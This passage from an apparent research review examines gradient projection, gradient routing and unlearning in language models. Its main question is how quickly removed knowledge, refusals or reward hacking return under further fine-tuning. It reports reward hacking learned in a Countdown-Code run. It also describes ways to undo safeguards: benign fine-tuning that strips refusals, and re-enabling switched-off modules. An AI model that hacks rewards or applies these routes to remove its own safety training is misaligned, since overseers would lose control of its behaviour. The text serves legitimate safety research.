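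The remedy there was to run Adam first and then project its step. In the example, projecting (1, −0.5) gives (0.75, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (1, 1) again. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) recommends giving Adam the full gradient and projecting only the resulting weight change, so that Adam's scales still reflect the full gradient. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares projection before and after Adam when fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks. It checks the constraint on the stored numbers, presumably because rounding can also break it. It also points out that even if the gradient passes the check before Adam, the actual step may still fail.

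Projecting last has a drawback, because the result may no longer lower the loss. Suppose the full gradient is (3, 1) and Adam divides its entries by 6 and 1, giving (0.5, 1). Projecting out (1, 1) leaves (−0.25, 0.25). The inner product of this with the gradient is −0.5, so a step against it raises the loss. Including Adam's scales in the projection avoids the problem. If D is the diagonal matrix of those scales (here 1/6 and 1) and u the removed direction, the update is

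d = Dg − (u·Dg / u·Du) Du

In the example, d is about (0.29, −0.29). It is perpendicular to u, and a small step against d lowers the loss. The formula leaves out momentum, which can make any optimizer raise the loss for a while.

GuardSpace avoids leakage without changing the optimizer, because the projector is part of the model during training. Each layer uses W' + BAP, where W' is frozen and P is the projector. Because P multiplies the product BA, the weight change stays within the permitted directions whatever steps Adam takes in B and A.

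## Does the behaviour return when the finished model is fine-tuned again?

A finished model may lack an unwanted behaviour because it never learned the behaviour, because later training suppressed it, or because the developer deleted the parameters that produced it. Ordinary tests may not distinguish these cases, but further fine-tuning can, since a suppressed behaviour usually returns much faster than a model learns it for the first time.

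### Why a suppressed behaviour returns quickly

Suppose that a behaviour depends on two weights. An early layer recognises the situation with strength a, and a later layer turns this into the behaviour with strength b, so the overall strength is ab. If the training data pushes this strength towards 1, with a loss of ½(ab − 1)², each step changes the weights by

a ← a + η(1 − ab)b

b ← b + η(1 − ab)a

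A model that never learned the behaviour might start with both weights, a and b, at 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the behaviour takes 24 steps to reach half strength. In a model that learned the behaviour before later training suppressed it, a may still be 1 while b is 0. This model shows no trace of the behaviour, but the behaviour reaches half strength in 6 steps because the large a gives b a large gradient.

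Deletion works fully only if it removes both weights, a and b. If it removes b but not a, the behaviour will return as fast as if training had only suppressed it.

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the finished model on examples of the removed behaviour. They either count the steps or examples needed to restore it, or fix the amount of training and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Any model can learn the behaviour eventually, so the result means little without a comparison. For routing during pretraining, the natural comparison is a model trained on filtered data. For methods applied during fine-tuning, it is the original model, fine-tuned on the behaviour for the first time.

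### Retraining after gradient routing

In their experiment with children's stories, Cloud and colleagues compared routing with filtering and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU starts from a model trained on all the data and fine-tunes it to corrupt its internal representations of the unwanted text. They retrained each model on 64 of the unwanted stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

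When all the unwanted stories were labelled, RMU raised the loss on them the most, but retraining undid most of that increase. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing ended with a higher loss than RMU, but it had also made the model worse in general, and the two methods were about equal after correcting for this. When some unwanted stories lacked labels, routing kept its advantage over filtering after retraining. This is some evidence that the retain parameters hadn't simply stored the unlabelled stories in a dormant form.

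In the virology experiment, the retraining was only 20 steps on two texts about hazardous biology. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on other biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text. The typical probability of the correct token was therefore about 17% lower than it was originally on biology and 3% lower on web text.

Cloud and colleagues call the results striking and interpret them as evidence of robust removal. However, they compared the retrained model with itself before the deletion, not with a model that had never seen virology. Two texts can't teach any model much virology, so the remaining gap of 0.18 doesn't show how much knowledge survived the deletion.

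Shilov and colleagues made the missing comparison for SGTM, a routing method that masks parameter gradients. They fine-tuned all the parameters of their models trained on Wikipedia, using equal amounts of biology and other text, until each model's biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
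| Weak filter (biology articles dropped) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (neighbouring subjects dropped too) | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Restoring biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps after SGTM or strict filtering as after RMU. Compared with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training set, it took about two-thirds as much biology text after SGTM and about a tenth as much after RMU. By this measure, the SGTM model was close to one that had never learned biology, while RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge.

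SGTM's general performance was slightly worse than the filtered models', which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's general loss. In the later stages, SGTM relearned biology at about the same pace as the matching checkpoint from the weak filter. This supports using SGTM in place of filtering, but doesn't show that SGTM is harder to reverse. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could get around SGTM, as they can with filtering, by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

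### Larger models and a fixed budget

Roland and colleagues instead gave each model a fixed amount of retraining. In their experiment with children's stories, this was 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table shows the compute ratio on those topics, where 1 means the model predicts them as well as one trained on everything.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
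| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GRAM, flagged stories never update shared parameters | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, flagged stories always update shared parameters | 0.89 | 0.97 |

MaxEnt, like RMU, works on a finished model, training it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Retraining closed about nine-tenths of the gap MaxEnt opened, but only about two-fifths of the gap under GRAM or filtering. The last two rows show why it matters where the gradients go. When flagged stories always updated the shared parameters, deleting the modules still lowered performance a little, but retraining recovered nearly all of that loss.

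The pattern was similar in a model with 800 million parameters, which Roland and colleagues retrained on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones recovered less of the removed knowledge. But the retraining budget stayed the same while the original training data increased with model size, so the larger models received proportionally less retraining. Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger budget would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. They also caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

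All these results assume that the developer has deleted the modules. If the modules are only switched off, anyone with access to the weights can switch them back on. Gradually raising a module's contribution from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of the model trained on all the data, without retraining.

Deletion offers less protection in fine-tuning, because it can at best return the model to what it could do beforehand. Ward and colleagues tested their largest GRAFT model by prompting it to cheat, which doesn't measure how quickly more training would bring the cheating back. Their Countdown-Code experiment suggests it could be quick, since ordinary reinforcement learning took the original model from rarely hacking to hacking on most prompts within a 200-step run. So even a GRAFT model that relearned hacking no faster than the original would be easy to corrupt.

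### When harmless fine-tuning undoes refusals

Refusals can disappear even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. They then fine-tuned all the parameters on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which took only 25 steps at their settings. ("Routing" here means the pathway inside the model that leads from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and is unrelated to gradient routing.)

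| Model | Safety examples used beforehand | Harmful requests fulfilled afterwards | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 256 | 85.7% | 66.5%, 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 59.6% | 63.1%, 47.2% |
| Qwen | 256 | 72.4% | 74.0%, 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 67.5% | 73.7%, 68.7% |

Llama lost so much general knowledge that the fine-tuning may have been too aggressive. Qwen is the clearer case because it lost most of its refusals but only three to five points of general knowledge.

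The refusals also came back easily. Training on ten safety examples returned the compliance rate to zero. Even without more training, starting the Llama model's replies with "I'm sorry" cut the compliance rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with more safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to changing only b and leaving a intact.

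Some of their evidence about the late layers is weaker than it looks. They copied activations at the start of the reply from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and copying those of the final layer restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost entirely determine the next word, so copying them would have restored the preference wherever the damage was. Copying from earlier layers helped less, which is more informative.

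They also found that refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one of the final layer's weight matrices, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They calculated this sensitivity from the gradients of the refusals' log-probability, which tend to grow when refusals become less likely. So the increase could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, but that wouldn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers.

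Guo and colleagues selected the 100 instructions whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama on them still produced compliance rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random instructions. A projection calculated once from the initial gradients might therefore remove too little. Recalculating it at every step could catch conflicts that arise later, but this protects the model only while the method is running.

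LoRA adapters gave partial protection. The two Llama models with extra safety training fulfilled 24.5% and 11.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 58.8% and 31.2% after fine-tuning on 5,000.

### What happens when the projection is lifted

SafeGrad's harmful scores and GRASP's misalignment rates come from models tested at the end of protected training, so they don't show how quickly either behaviour would return if someone then fine-tuned the model without projection.

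There is little reason to expect projection to slow the behaviour's return. Exact projection stops the weights from moving along the protected directions during training, but doesn't make them harder to move along those directions later. In the two-weight example, if projection holds both a and b at 0.1, the model still takes 24 steps to reach half strength once the projection is lifted, whether the protected run lasted 10 steps or 10,000.

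Relearning can be faster than this if the projection blocks only part of the behaviour. If it holds b at 0.1 but allows a to change, a grows to 0.58 over 50 protected steps. The behaviour's strength is still below 0.06, so a test at the end of training might not detect it. Once the projection is removed, the behaviour reaches half strength in 11 steps instead of 24. GRASP could allow this faster relearning because it blocks one input-output pair per matrix, and earlier layers can still strengthen the input.

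Relearning can also be slower than usual if someone fine-tunes the model on the same data again. A model that has learned to write insecure code through other directions already predicts most of the training examples well, so they produce smaller gradients, including any part that would teach the persona. New examples that the model predicts less well would produce larger gradients again.
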